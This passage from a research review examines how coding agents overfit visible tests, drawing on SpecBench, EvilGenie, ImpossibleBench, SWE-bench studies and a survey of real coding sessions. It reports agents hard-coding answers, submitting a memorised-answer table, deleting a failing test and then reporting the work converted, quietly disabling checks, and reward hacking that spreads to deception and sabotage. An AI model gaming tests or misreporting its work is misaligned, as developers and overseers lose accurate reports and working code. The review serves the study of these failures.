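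Nine problems are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the contrast with ImpossibleBench is large. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely to hard-code a correct but arbitrary answer than a wrong one.

Contradictory tests leave some doubt about agents' intent. Gabor and colleagues point out that in many of ImpossibleBench's cases, the agent corrected a faulty test. The instructions forbade this, but many developers would otherwise want it. ImpossibleBench also tests agents only when they have no legitimate way to pass, so its results are weak evidence of how often agents cheat on tasks they could finish.

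An agent's response to an impossible test depends partly on its options. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) found that agents hacked significantly less when they were given a way to report defective tests and a policy against reward hacking. Instructions alone may have little effect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports the hacking rates that METR published in 2025: 80% with the original prompt, 80% with an added request not to cheat, and 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

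A model's written reasoning can give more direct evidence of intent. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) used language models to score whether this reasoning showed the model judging its solution against the intended task, predicting what the grader would accept, and finding a way to exploit the difference. An agent that does all three and then submits the exploit is gaming the tests on any reasonable definition. An agent could write isolated SQL handlers without doing any of them. Scoring the reasoning behind SpecBench's programs the same way would show how many came from agents that were gaming the tests and how many did not, as far as agents write down what they are doing.

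### Why hidden tests add little in EvilGenie

Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests added little to a language model judge, which seems to conflict with SpecBench's reliance on them. Their counts on the fair problems help explain the result. Of the nine solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, four were honest attempts, three used heuristic shortcuts, and two had hard-coded answers. Failing a hidden test was therefore almost as likely to indicate an honest mistake as a shortcut or hard-coded answer. As the judge, GPT-5 had one false positive on these problems and missed no known case.

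Hidden tests also failed to flag most of the shortcuts. Three heuristic solutions passed every hidden test, and another 27 heuristic or hard-coded solutions failed the visible tests, so those 27 never looked like successes. The judge could still recognise them from the code.

Unlike SpecBench's combined tests, EvilGenie's hidden tests tend to miss the same things as its visible tests, because both come from the same collection. EvilGenie's programs are also short contest solutions that a judge can easily read in full. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on larger programs, citing ImpossibleBench's finding that judges were substantially less accurate on SWE-bench than on contest problems.

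Another difference is that EvilGenie tests whether the agent tried to cheat, which a reader can often see in the code, while SpecBench tests whether the program works. A judge looking for signs of cheating could correctly find none in a database with isolated handlers, even though the database was broken.

### What training on test results teaches

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If the reward is for passing a test suite, an exploit that passes gets the same reward as a correct program. Rogero calls it "almost tautologically true" that successful hacking in training makes later hacking more likely.

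Several experiments support this. Zhao and colleagues cite Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which found that reinforcement learning raised exploit rates from 0.6% to 13.9%. They also cite *Countdown-Code* (2026), in which training on examples where just 1% showed cheating led to severe hacking during later reinforcement learning. Rogero describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, examined cases where a grader's preferences conflicted with human instructions. OpenAI's o3 model increasingly favoured the grader as training progressed.

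In a 2025 Anthropic experiment that Rogero summarises, models that learned to hack their training tasks also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. In a follow-up, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute found some of the same effect outside Anthropic's training environments.

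But training on tests doesn't always produce hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a failed first attempt to elicit it by reinforcement learning, mainly in the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3. A model has to try an exploit before training can reinforce it, and small models may rarely find one. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* offers some support for this explanation. In its test environment, hacking appeared only above a certain model size, and only in models that also showed measurable signs of modelling the grader.

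Training may also explain why agents search for answers. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models unseen software problems in an environment designed to prevent answers from leaking. Nearly every model searched for them anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers. That is plausible, but the searches don't prove it, because a stuck agent can't know there are no answers to find until it looks.

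All these experiments track deliberate exploits or a preference for the grader's approval. Most of SpecBench's gap seems to come instead from narrow code that models write without trying to cheat, and the experiments don't measure whether training on test results makes that code narrower. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding one for passing the visible tests and the other for passing hidden tests that combine features. If the first copy then showed larger gaps on new programs, the reward would be the likely cause.

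### Do newer models overfit less?

The evidence on deliberate gaming shows no consistent trend. Gabor and colleagues added Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to EvilGenie in May 2026 and found no significant change in gaming rates over time across all models, though rates fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. Anthropic reported a similar improvement on its own hacking-prone tasks, where Claude Sonnet 4 failed the hidden tests 5% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 failed 1%.

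Gabor and colleagues caution that models hack less on problems they can solve, so hacking on a fixed benchmark may decline simply because the problems have become easy for newer models. Similarly, Rogero reports that models that didn't hack the standard tasks in Thaman's benchmark sometimes hacked harder versions.

METR's results for OpenAI's models show no such decline. GPT-5 hacked in 18 of 789 runs, or 2.3%. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. The model cheated so much that METR didn't consider the results a robust measure of its abilities.

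Studies also disagree on how a model's ability affects the results. Rogero reports that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found more hacking in more capable models, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench also found more hacking in more capable models, except for Claude models, while SpecBench found that more capable models had smaller gaps. The findings differ partly because SpecBench counts accidental narrowness, while Cursor and ImpossibleBench count apparent cheating. A more capable model could easily do less of the first and more of the second.

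The environment can affect how often agents cheat as much as the model does. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on tasks from an early version of MirrorCode. Its successor, Opus 4.7, submitted a bypass in one of 200 SWE-Marathon runs. Claude Opus 4.8 submitted a bypass in 1% of its SWE-Marathon runs. But when Cursor had another model review 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts at SWE-bench Pro problems, the reviewing model judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution, instead of working one out, in 63% of the successful fixes.

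The gap is an especially poor measure of gaming when agents retrieve solutions. The original developers' fix usually passes both the visible and hidden tests, so an agent that finds and submits it usually has a gap of zero. If a newer model looks up answers where an older one would have written narrow code, the measured gap will shrink even though the newer model is gaming the benchmark more.

On tasks of fixed difficulty, newer models probably write less narrowly fitted code, judging mainly by SpecBench's results for stronger models. They still write some, since the recent models that Cole and colleagues tested had gaps of at least 10 points. There is no good evidence that newer models game tests less often overall, and the rate seems to depend heavily on the developer and the environment. It is clearer that their methods have changed. Rogero finds that more capable models hack in more sophisticated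 ways, and recent models often try to find the answer or the hidden tests instead of just memorising the tests they can see.

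## Does it happen in real repositories and projects?

Agents also write changes to real projects that pass the available tests but turn out to be wrong, though this evidence is harder to interpret than SpecBench's. Developers often ask agents to change existing code, and a bug report rarely comes with tests that define the right fix, so the agent or another model has to write them. Researchers can then use the tests the project's developers wrote for the original fix as hidden tests.

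### Program repair before language models

Test overfitting first became a research problem in automated program repair. A repair tool takes a faulty program and a test suite in which at least one test fails, then tries edits until every test passes. Early tools generally had no description of the intended behaviour apart from the tests, so any edit that passed them counted as a repair. Researchers call such a patch "plausible", whether or not it is correct. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith et al., 2015) showed with student programs that these patches can pass the tests the tool used and fail others. Ahmed and colleagues credit this work with inspiring their own study, which examines the same problem with language models and widely used open-source projects.

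### Bug fixes checked with model-written tests

Ahmed and colleagues at IBM used 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified. For each issue, a system called Agentless wrote a patch, and another system, e-Otter++, wrote a test from the bug report and the old code. Both systems used the same language model, either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o. The researchers then ran the developers' tests on the patches that passed the model-written test. Those developers' tests included the ones written for the original fix and older ones that should still pass.

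| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First patches that passed the model-written test | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the developers' tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Further patches that passed after refinement | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, failed the developers' tests | 14 (63.6%) | 13 (59.1%) |

Agentless wrote the first patches without seeing the model-written test, so the failures among them don't come from fitting code to that test. They show how often a wrong patch passes a model-written test. Either the patch or the test may be at fault, since a patch that misses most of the bug can pass a vague test. Ahmed and colleagues didn't try to separate the two causes, which would have meant studying many patches by hand.

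The overfitting in the refined patches is closer to that in SpecBench. On 220 issues, Claude's first patch failed the model-written test. For each issue, Ahmed and colleagues gave the model the test, its output and the changed functions, and had it revise either the patch or the test, for up to 15 rounds. Only 22 patches ended up passing the model-written test, and 14 of those failed the developers' tests.

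That is nearly three times the failure rate of the first patches, but refinement may not fully explain the difference. The 22 patches all come from issues that the model had trouble with at first, so those issues are probably harder than average. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 63.6% runs from about 43% to 80%. In four of the 22 cases, the model changed the test, so the patch may have passed partly because the test became easier.

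The practical benefit of refinement was small, a net gain of five issues out of 220. Eight of the 22 refined patches passed the developers' tests, but one of those eight was for an issue that already had a correct patch. Refinement also broke correct patches for two other issues.

Better visible tests greatly reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, because even accurate tests of a fix don't check what else the patch changes. In a separate experiment, Ahmed and colleagues gave the loop the developers' own tests for each fix. Of the 223 Claude patches that passed these tests, 13 (5.8%) broke older behaviour covered by the project's other tests. Of the 194 GPT-4o patches that passed, 22 (11.3%) did.

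All these percentages rely on the developers' tests to judge correctness, but some SWE-bench tests reject valid fixes, so a few of the failed patches may have been correct. Memorisation of the original fixes could instead make the models' results look too good. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised SWE-bench Verified projects by rewording the bug reports and by renaming, reordering and rewriting code without changing what it did. The pass rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The disguise didn't lower pass rates on issues created after the models' release, which suggests the models had relied partly on memory on the older ones.

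Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o are also several generations old. The IBM figures are good evidence that this kind of failure occurs in real repositories, but they don't give its current rate.

### Patches that pass the developers' tests and are still wrong

A patch that passes the developers' tests can still be wrong, so the IBM study may have counted some faulty patches as correct. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) looked for such patches among those counted as successes for three coding tools on SWE-bench Verified.

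SWE-bench grades a patch by running only the test files that the original fix changed, so it can miss broken behaviour that other test files would catch. When Wang and colleagues ran every test file in each project, 7.8% of the patches that had counted as correct failed. This alone lowered the tools' success rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

They then looked for errors that no existing test would catch. Their method, PatchDiff, gives a language model the tool's patch, the original fix and the surrounding code, and prompts it to write a test that passes on one version and fails on the other. Such a test shows that the two patches behave differently on at least one input.

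One example comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy refuses to create a point with imaginary coordinates. With automatic evaluation switched off, it also refused ordinary points such as (1, 2), because the function that extracts the imaginary part returned something that Python treated as true even when there was no imaginary part. The tool's patch and the original fix dealt with this differently:

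| Point created with evaluation off | Before any fix | Tool's patch | Original fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Refused | Accepted | Accepted |
| (i, 1) | Refused | Accepted | Refused |

The tool's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off, while the original fix keeps the check but corrects how it tests whether the imaginary part is zero. Both patches stop the crash in the bug report, so both passed the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff generated a test that checks whether creating the point (i, 1) raises an error, which happens only with the original fix.

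PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches counted as correct. A difference isn't necessarily an error, because a bug report may allow several good fixes. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 (28.6%) certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all the patches counted as correct were wrong, which would inflate the tools' success rates by a little over 6 percentage points.

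The tools had no access to the tests used to grade their patches, so the patches didn't overfit those tests. The 11% means that if a developer accepted patches because they passed the same tests, about one accepted patch in nine would be wrong. These tools date from early 2025 or before, but Yao and colleagues' more recent study also found many faults in passing patches.

### Fixes that a reviewer would send back

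A project's maintainers can also reject a patch that fixes the reported bug. For example, a patch for Pydantic, a Python data validation library, added the requested feature by changing a public interface. A reviewer pointed out that this would break other people's code and suggested adding an optional parameter instead.

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned review comments of this kind into tests. Its 303 repair tasks come from 75 open-source Python projects. For each task, a model planted a bug in working code and adapted a requirement from a real review comment to fit it. One set of tests checks that the bug is gone, and another checks that the requirement is met. The agent sees neither set, but it gets a written description of both the bug and the requirement.

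In one task, a function that exports data to a file must raise an error when given a number type that the file format doesn't support. The reviewer requires the error message to name the unsupported type. A patch with a vague error message would fix the bug but fail this requirement. The test is fair if the task description asks for the name.

He and colleagues ran every task twice with each model, once with the reviewer's requirement in the description and once without it.

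| Model | Patches that fixed the bug when told the requirement | Of these, failed the requirement | Failed the requirement when not told it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 29.5% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 35.8% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 35.6% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 53.6% | 79.2% |

In total, 221 of 644 patches (34.3%) fixed the bug but failed a requirement that the agent had been given in writing. Describing the requirement helped, but it also seemed to make the bugs harder to fix. GPT-5.4-mini fixed 71.6% of the bugs without the description and 61.7% with it, while GPT-5.5's rate hardly changed. Each model attempted each task only once in each condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

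Some of the requirements resemble those that overfitted code usually misses. In one group, the fix must cover more than the reported case. GPT-5.5 met these requirements in 63.0% of the patches that fixed the bug, compared with 81.6% for requirements to treat a missing value differently from an empty one.

The 34.3% doesn't estimate how many ordinary patches a maintainer would reject. He and colleagues kept only tasks where a natural fix could violate the requirement, so such tasks are more common in the benchmark than in everyday work. But maintainers also reject patches for reasons no test can check, such as confusing code. SWE-Gate shows that current models often miss a stated requirement while fixing the bug. It can't show whether visible tests cause this, because the agents weren't given any of the grading tests.

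### Twenty changes in a row

Cuadron and Gupta built sequences of 20 changes, which show what happens when an agent keeps working on the same project in a way that separate bug fixes can't. On average, the ten models they tested finished 51% of the sequences with every hidden test passing, ranging from 39.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 66.7% for Claude Opus 5.5.

The agents wrote and ran their own tests, but passing them was poor evidence that a change was correct. In 97% of cases, the agent ran some tests before submitting a change. Overall, 8.6% of submissions failed the hidden tests for the requested change, compared with 8.3% of those where the agent's last checks had passed. Cuadron and Gupta also report that the last checks had passed in 59% of the failures. These figures imply that the last checks had passed for about 61% of all submissions, and that the other submissions failed about 9.1%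 of the time. Submissions whose last checks had passed therefore had a failure rate less than one percentage point lower than the rest.

This fits Sion and April's warning that an agent can misread a request and then write tests that repeat the mistake. Cuadron and Gupta write that the agents "test what they wrote, not what was asked".

Regressions, changes that worked but broke something older, were the most common type of first failure in a sequence. Cuadron and Gupta counted 1,251 regressions that broke a previously passing test. In 1,111 of them (89%), the broken tests included ones for behaviour the same agent had added earlier in the sequence. The agent had never seen those tests, and it started each change with no memory of its previous work.

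In one sequence, GPT-5.6 Sol had to let users combine several decorators, which are wrappers that change how a function behaves. It checked the project's history and found that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit". It concluded that no existing behaviour needed preserving and redesigned them. But it had added those decorators itself, in response to the eighth request, and the redesign broke two hidden tests for that request. As in SpecBench, two features that each worked when the agent wrote them didn't work together.

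A language model reran the suspicious cases and attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests (17%) to the hidden tests rather than to the agent, because a test was stricter than the written request or contradicted it. Models also wrote the requests, using the hidden tests as a guide, and no human has yet checked a sample of those requests.

### Agent-built code, human-built code and visible tests

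In Cuadron and Gupta's study, agents did almost as well building on their own code as on the developers' code when the earlier changes had all passed their hidden tests. The average difference across eleven models was about one point.

The difference also didn't grow steadily as agent-written changes accumulated. After 14 such changes, success on the agent-built code ranged from 3.3 points lower to 2.8 points higher for the five models in the original comparison, with margins of error of several points.

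To see whether visible tests affected this comparison, Cuadron and Gupta ran it twice. In one run, the project included the developers' tests for all the earlier changes, and the agent could read and run them. In the other run, those tests were absent. The tests for the new change were hidden in both runs.

| | Tests for earlier changes | Tests for the new change |
|---|---|---|
| First run | Visible | Hidden |
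| Second run | Hidden | Hidden |

Visible tests raised success by 4 to 5 points for both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement was about the same on agent-built and human-built code, so the gap in success rates between the two barely changed. Technical problems disrupted one run for each of the other two models in this experiment, so their success rates with and without visible tests aren't comparable.

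Cuadron and Gupta give two reasons for the improvement. The visible tests showed the agent when it had broken older behaviour, and they revealed names and conventions that the next hidden tests relied on. Only the first clearly makes the software better. Knowing the names and conventions partly helps the agent match details of the hidden tests, although following a project's conventions is also good practice.

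Unlike SpecBench, this experiment can't show whether agents overfit the tests for the work in progress, because the agents never saw any of those tests. The results suggest that giving an agent a project's existing tests is useful, with no sign that it makes the next change narrower.

The projects were also small. Half had 424 lines of code or fewer when their first sequence began, and a typical sequence added about 2,200 lines in the developers' version. Most SpecBench tasks are much larger, so we can infer little from these results about programs with tens of thousands of lines.

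### A 186,000-line compiler

Claude's C Compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, is much larger. Zhao and colleagues found that it passed 97.8% of SpecBench's 46 visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the 299 hidden ones, failing one visible test and 50 hidden ones.

The gap between these scores is far below the median gap for compilers that agents wrote during SpecBench runs. But 150 of the 299 hidden tests come from GCC's test suite, which the developers of Claude's C Compiler used while building it.

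Zhao and colleagues don't give separate scores for the two halves of the hidden suite. If the compiler passes all 150 GCC tests, all 50 failures are among the other 149, so it passes 99 of those, or about 66%. The gap on the non-GCC tests would then be about 31 points, more than twice the published figure. If the compiler fails some GCC tests, its score on the others is higher than 66%.

A low score on the other tests still wouldn't mean that the compiler gets a third of ordinary programs wrong, because most of its hidden failures come from invalid programs that it accepts but should reject. The hidden suite has 61 tests of invalid programs and 238 of valid ones. If at least 26 of the 50 failures involve invalid programs, at most 24 involve valid ones, so the compiler would handle at least about 90% of the valid programs correctly, within about 8 points of its visible score.

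| Hidden tests | Number | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 299 | 83.3% |
| From outside the GCC suite | 149 | About 66%, if it passes every GCC test |
| Valid programs | 238 | At least 90%, if most failures are invalid programs |

The 90% figure is most relevant to someone compiling a finished, correct program, but the failures on invalid programs matter more to someone writing new code. Programmers expect the compiler to report code that breaks the rules of C, and if it doesn't, they may not notice the mistake until the program misbehaves.

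This compiler is a single case, and it differs from the SpecBench runs in several ways. It had human guidance and a large established test suite during development, while SpecBench's agents worked alone with 46 visible tests and limited time. Any of these differences could explain its smaller gap.

### Coding agents in everyday use

Benchmarks use preselected tasks and tests, so they can't show how often agents mislead developers in ordinary work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, which makes tools for analysing AI agents. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own staff and systems.

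A language model read each session's transcript and looked for two kinds of behaviour. Zhang calls the first "overselling success", which includes declaring unfinished work complete and concealing errors. The second is "monitor evasion", where an agent weakens checks or reviews of its work without permission, for example by quietly disabling tests. The model marked a case as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences such as deploying unreviewed code to production.

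| | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

Zhang summarises the rate as around 2% for each behaviour, but that figure covers only the SWE-chat sessions. Across both sets, the rate is about 1%. The large difference between the two sets could come from the users, the tasks, the models or how people supervised the agents. Each model also worked on a different selection of sessions, so the data can't show which models behave best.

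In one of the severe cases, an agent had to convert a project's integration tests, which check that several parts of a program work together, after removing an old feature. One test kept failing, so the agent deleted it. In its written reasoning, the agent mentioned the deletion and noted that most of the core functionality still worked, but in its summary to the user it listed the integration tests as converted. A developer who ran the remaining tests would have seen them all pass.

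The severe rate is probably lower than the overall rate of misleading reports, because it excludes milder exaggerations and Zhang designed the judging model's instructions to avoid false alarms in severe cases. The judging model can also wrongly flag some reports and miss others.

These rates measure what agents did and said, not whether their code was correct. Nobody ran hidden tests on the finished work, so a 2% rate of severe overselling doesn't mean the other 98% of sessions produced working code. An agent can write a faulty change, see its own tests pass and sincerely report success. Most of the failed submissions in Cuadron and Gupta's experiments followed a passing test run, and the judging model would have little reason to flag such a session from its transcript.

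## Does giving the agent more attempts help?

When an agent fails, a developer can let it try again, as often as the budget allows, and keep a version that passes the visible tests. Repeated attempts produce more passing programs. The share of those programs that are correct depends on how often the agent writes a correct program compared with how often it writes a wrong one that passes the tests.

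### Stopping at the first pass

Suppose each attempt has a probability p of producing a correct program, which passes the tests, and a probability q of producing a wrong program that passes anyway. All other attempts fail, and the developer discards them. If the attempts are independent and the developer stops at the first pass, the program they keep is correct with probability

p / (p + q)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, because more attempts only make it likelier that something passes. With up to N attempts, the chance of ending up with a correct program is

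p / (p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)^N)

When q = 0.02, about 95% of accepted programs are correct on an easy task with p = 0.40, but only 33% are correct on a hard task with p = 0.01.

| Result | 1 attempt | Up to 10 | Up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task: correct program | 40% | 94.8% | 95.2% |
| Easy task: wrong program that passes | 2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Hard task: correct program | 1% | 8.8% | 31.7% |
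| Hard task: wrong program that passes | 2% | 17.5% | 63.5% |

With a hundred attempts at the hard task, the agent will almost certainly produce a program that passes the visible tests, but that program is twice as likely to be wrong as correct. Running the agent is worthwhile only if the harm to the developer from a wrong program is less than p/q times the benefit of a correct one. That limit is 20 times the benefit on the easy task and half the benefit on the hard one.

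Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this argument when some researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by trying until their code passed. They had models write 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They kept the first solution that passed the original tests, then graded it with a larger suite. When they counted the harm of a wrong program as four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free.

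A limit of five attempts makes sense because p and q differ between tasks. If they were the same for every task, the best limit would be either zero or unlimited. Suppose half of a developer's tasks are like the easy one above and half are like the hard one. After one attempt at each, 91% of the passing programs are correct. With up to 100 attempts at each, only 65% are, because the agent finishes the easy tasks early and nearly all later passes come from hard ones.

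*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) extends the formula to tests that sometimes reject correct programs and to attempts by several models. It also confirms a 2024 result that stronger models' wrong programs are more likely to pass the tests. Across 17 models, the share of wrong HumanEval programs that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model's passing programs can still be more likely to be correct, because it writes fewer wrong programs. If Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, about 88% of Vicuna-7B's passing programs would be correct, compared with 97% of GPT-4o's.

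Large programs probably resemble the hard task. If p falls as programs grow and q stays the same, a pass becomes weaker evidence that a program is correct, even though the tests accept no more wrong programs. SpecBench doesn't report p and q, but no combination of agent and model passed SWE-Marathon's hidden checks in more than 30% of its attempts.

Tests that agents write for themselves can be very poor at selecting correct programs. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark where agents develop software in stages, the agents' own tests passed at the end of 73.8% of stages. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, so p is about 39% and q is about 35%. Picking stages at random would have worked almost as well, since 50.4% of all stages passed the hidden tests. When the previous stage had failed, only 24.5% of the stages that passed the agents' own tests also passed the hidden tests.

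### SpecBench's search strategies

In SpecBench, the agent usually revises an existing version instead of starting again, and the visible tests give each version a percentage score, so the formula doesn't apply directly. But a search that selects versions by their visible scores can still pick a wrong program over a better one.

Zhao and colleagues compared three strategies:

- Linear has the agent revise its latest version at every step and returns the last one.
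- Autoresearch also follows a single chain of revisions, but keeps the version with the highest visible score.
- AIDE builds a tree of versions. At each step it picks the most promising one, normally the highest-scoring, and has the agent draft a new approach, fix a bug or improve the code. The agent sees the history that led to that version but not the other branches.

Suppose three successive versions pass 60%, 85% and 80% of the visible tests. If the search stopped there, Linear would return the 80% version and Autoresearch the 85% version. If the search continued, AIDE would normally start a new branch from the 85% version.

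The choice of strategy made little difference to Claude Code, whose gap stayed between 43 and 48 points under all three. Codex had its highest hidden score under AIDE and its largest gap under Autoresearch. OpenCode had both its largest gap and its lowest hidden score under AIDE. No strategy was best for every agent, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the strategy affects the gap less than the model's ability does.

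### How AIDE discarded a genuine compiler

The Codex run that ended with the table of memorised answers had earlier produced a genuine 7,900-line compiler. AIDE selected the table because it passed 97% of the visible tests, while the compiler passed 53%. AIDE did not use the hidden test scores, which were 0% for the table and 43% for the compiler.

Autoresearch's rule would have selected the same version. Linear would have returned whichever version came last, regardless of score. A strategy that builds on the highest-scoring version also tends to abandon the compiler. Even if the agent had improved the compiler from 53% to 80%, the table would still have ranked above it.

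Longer searches give an agent more chances to find an exploit, and one is enough if the agent keeps its highest-scoring attempt. If each step had a 1% chance of producing a table like this, the chance of at least one would be about 5% over 5 steps and 39% over 50.

### The gap over the course of a run

If agents wrote brittle code at first and repaired it later, the gap would shrink as the search went on. Zhao and colleagues tested this by charting, at every step, the average gap across the middle half of the runs, which shows typical behaviour, and the 90th-percentile gap.

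The typical gap never reached zero for any agent. OpenCode had the largest typical gap for most of the search. Codex and Claude Code started with smaller gaps, but these rose clearly in the later steps. The typical gap also rose late in the search under AIDE and Linear but stayed flatter under Autoresearch. The 90th-percentile gap persisted throughout and often grew.

In these charts, more steps don't reliably close the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates. This doesn't show that more steps make programs worse, because the gap can widen while both rates rise. A chart of the hidden pass rate at each step would show whether the extra steps improved the programs.

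### Faster kernels that don't speed up training

Zhao and colleagues' earlier study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, found a larger change over a run. It covered GPU kernels (small programs for graphics processors) and heuristic algorithms. On the kernel tasks, the gap between apparent and real success grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100.

These percentages measure something different from SpecBench's gap.

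| Tasks | Score the agent sees | Hidden score | What the researchers report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecBench programs | Share of single-feature tests passed | Share of combined-feature tests passed | Difference between the two pass rates |
| GPU kernels | Speed of the kernel run by itself | Training speed of a whole AI model that uses the kernel | Share of tasks where the kernel got faster but training didn't |
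| Heuristic algorithms | Score on a few problem instances | Score on the full hidden set | Share of tasks where only the visible score improved |

A genuine kernel speedup can still count as reward hacking in this study. Suppose a kernel accounts for 2% of training time and the agent makes it twice as fast, which cuts training time by 1%. If fitting the new kernel into the model adds 1.5%, training gets slower overall.

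Real progress could also have continued while the figure rose to 57.8%. Suppose that at step 10, 40% of the kernels are faster in isolation and 14% speed up training, and that at step 100 the figures are 80% and 22%. The difference grows from 26 points to 58, but real successes also increase. The reported 57.8% at step 100 is also hard to reconcile with the study's overall result, which classes 73.8% of the kernel optimisations as reward hacking even though every run lasted 100 steps.

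A different search procedure may lower the rate of reward hacking without reducing the budget. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent repeatedly rewrite the code of another, which began as a simplified version of AIDE. They kept rewrites that produced better hidden scores on other kinds of task, then tested some of the resulting agents on 38 combinations of a kernel and a model to train. The original agent reward hacked on 21 combinations (55%), an intermediate version on 15 (39%) and the final version on 12 (32%).

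The original agent always built on its highest-scoring version. The final agent alternates between five styles of drafting and regularly starts a new branch from its best version in a different style. But its prompts also include a warning that its score will be based on hidden data, and Srikanth and colleagues don't identify which change lowered the rate.

### When more attempts do help

More attempts help most when the tests rarely accept a wrong program, as with the public tests in CodeContests, a set of programming contest problems. In Iyengar's study of these problems, raising the budget from 4 to 256 units per problem increased the success rate from 2.9% to 15.3%, with the mix of models chosen separately for each budget. One unit covers roughly one attempt by a small model.

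Extra attempts also help more when the method for choosing between them is better. In *SWE-World* (2026), an agent fixed 55.0% of the SWE-bench Verified bugs with one attempt each. When it made eight attempts per bug and a model chose between them by predicting test results, it fixed 68.2%. With two older selection models, eight attempts gave only 59.4% and 59.6%.

Strict filtering can lower an agent's success rate if it has only one attempt. Iyengar found that rejecting patches a language model rated as doubtful lowered an agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some rejected patches were correct and the agent had no others to submit. His method used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter filter for four or more.

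Extra steps can also help an agent that would otherwise run out of turns. *SWE-Master* (2026) raised the limit on an agent's turns from 25 to 150, and the success rate of its best model rose to 61.4%. This benefit differs from that of choosing among finished programs, and it probably also matters for SpecBench's largest tasks, where an agent needs many steps just to write the code.

Consistent scoring seems essential for longer searches. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 30 machine-learning competitions for up to 72 hours and measured where they would have ranked among the human entrants. They compared a version in which the researchers scored every attempt on the same hidden data with one in which the agents chose their own data and reported their own scores.

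| How the search worked | Average percentile after 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hidden data, building on earlier attempts | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Fixed hidden data, separate attempts | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Agents' own data and scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the stall in the last row to lucky data splits and scoring bugs rather than memorised answers. As evidence, they found that choosing the final program with the data used during the search worked almost as well as choosing it with data the search hadn't used. But their search data was a random sample of the competition's own examples, whereas SpecBench's visible tests leave out combinations of features altogether. Scoring those tests more consistently wouldn't add the missing combinations.

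Developers who have no way to choose between passing programs can also save attempts by stopping at the first one that passes, because further independent attempts don't improve the odds that the program they keep is correct. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, stopping there cost 5% to 25% less and gave about the same success rate. Spending the savings on problems that still had no passing program raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

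## Which tests and checks narrow the gap?

Extra attempts help most when the tests rarely accept a wrong program, so the obvious remedy is to improve the tests. The simplest way is to show the agent the kind of test it would otherwise fail.

### Adding combined features to the visible tests

Zhao and colleagues gave agents one of three visible test suites on SpecBench and graded every program on the same hidden suite. One visible suite had the usual single-feature tests, another added tests that combine features, and the largest added combinations about as hard as those in the hidden suite.

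Adding tests of combinations cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, but on the C compiler the gap rose by 25 points. On several other tasks, it barely changed no matter how many tests the agents could see.

The SQL result makes sense because a visible query that groups by a joined column gives the agent a concrete failure to debug, and a proper fix also makes many hidden queries work.

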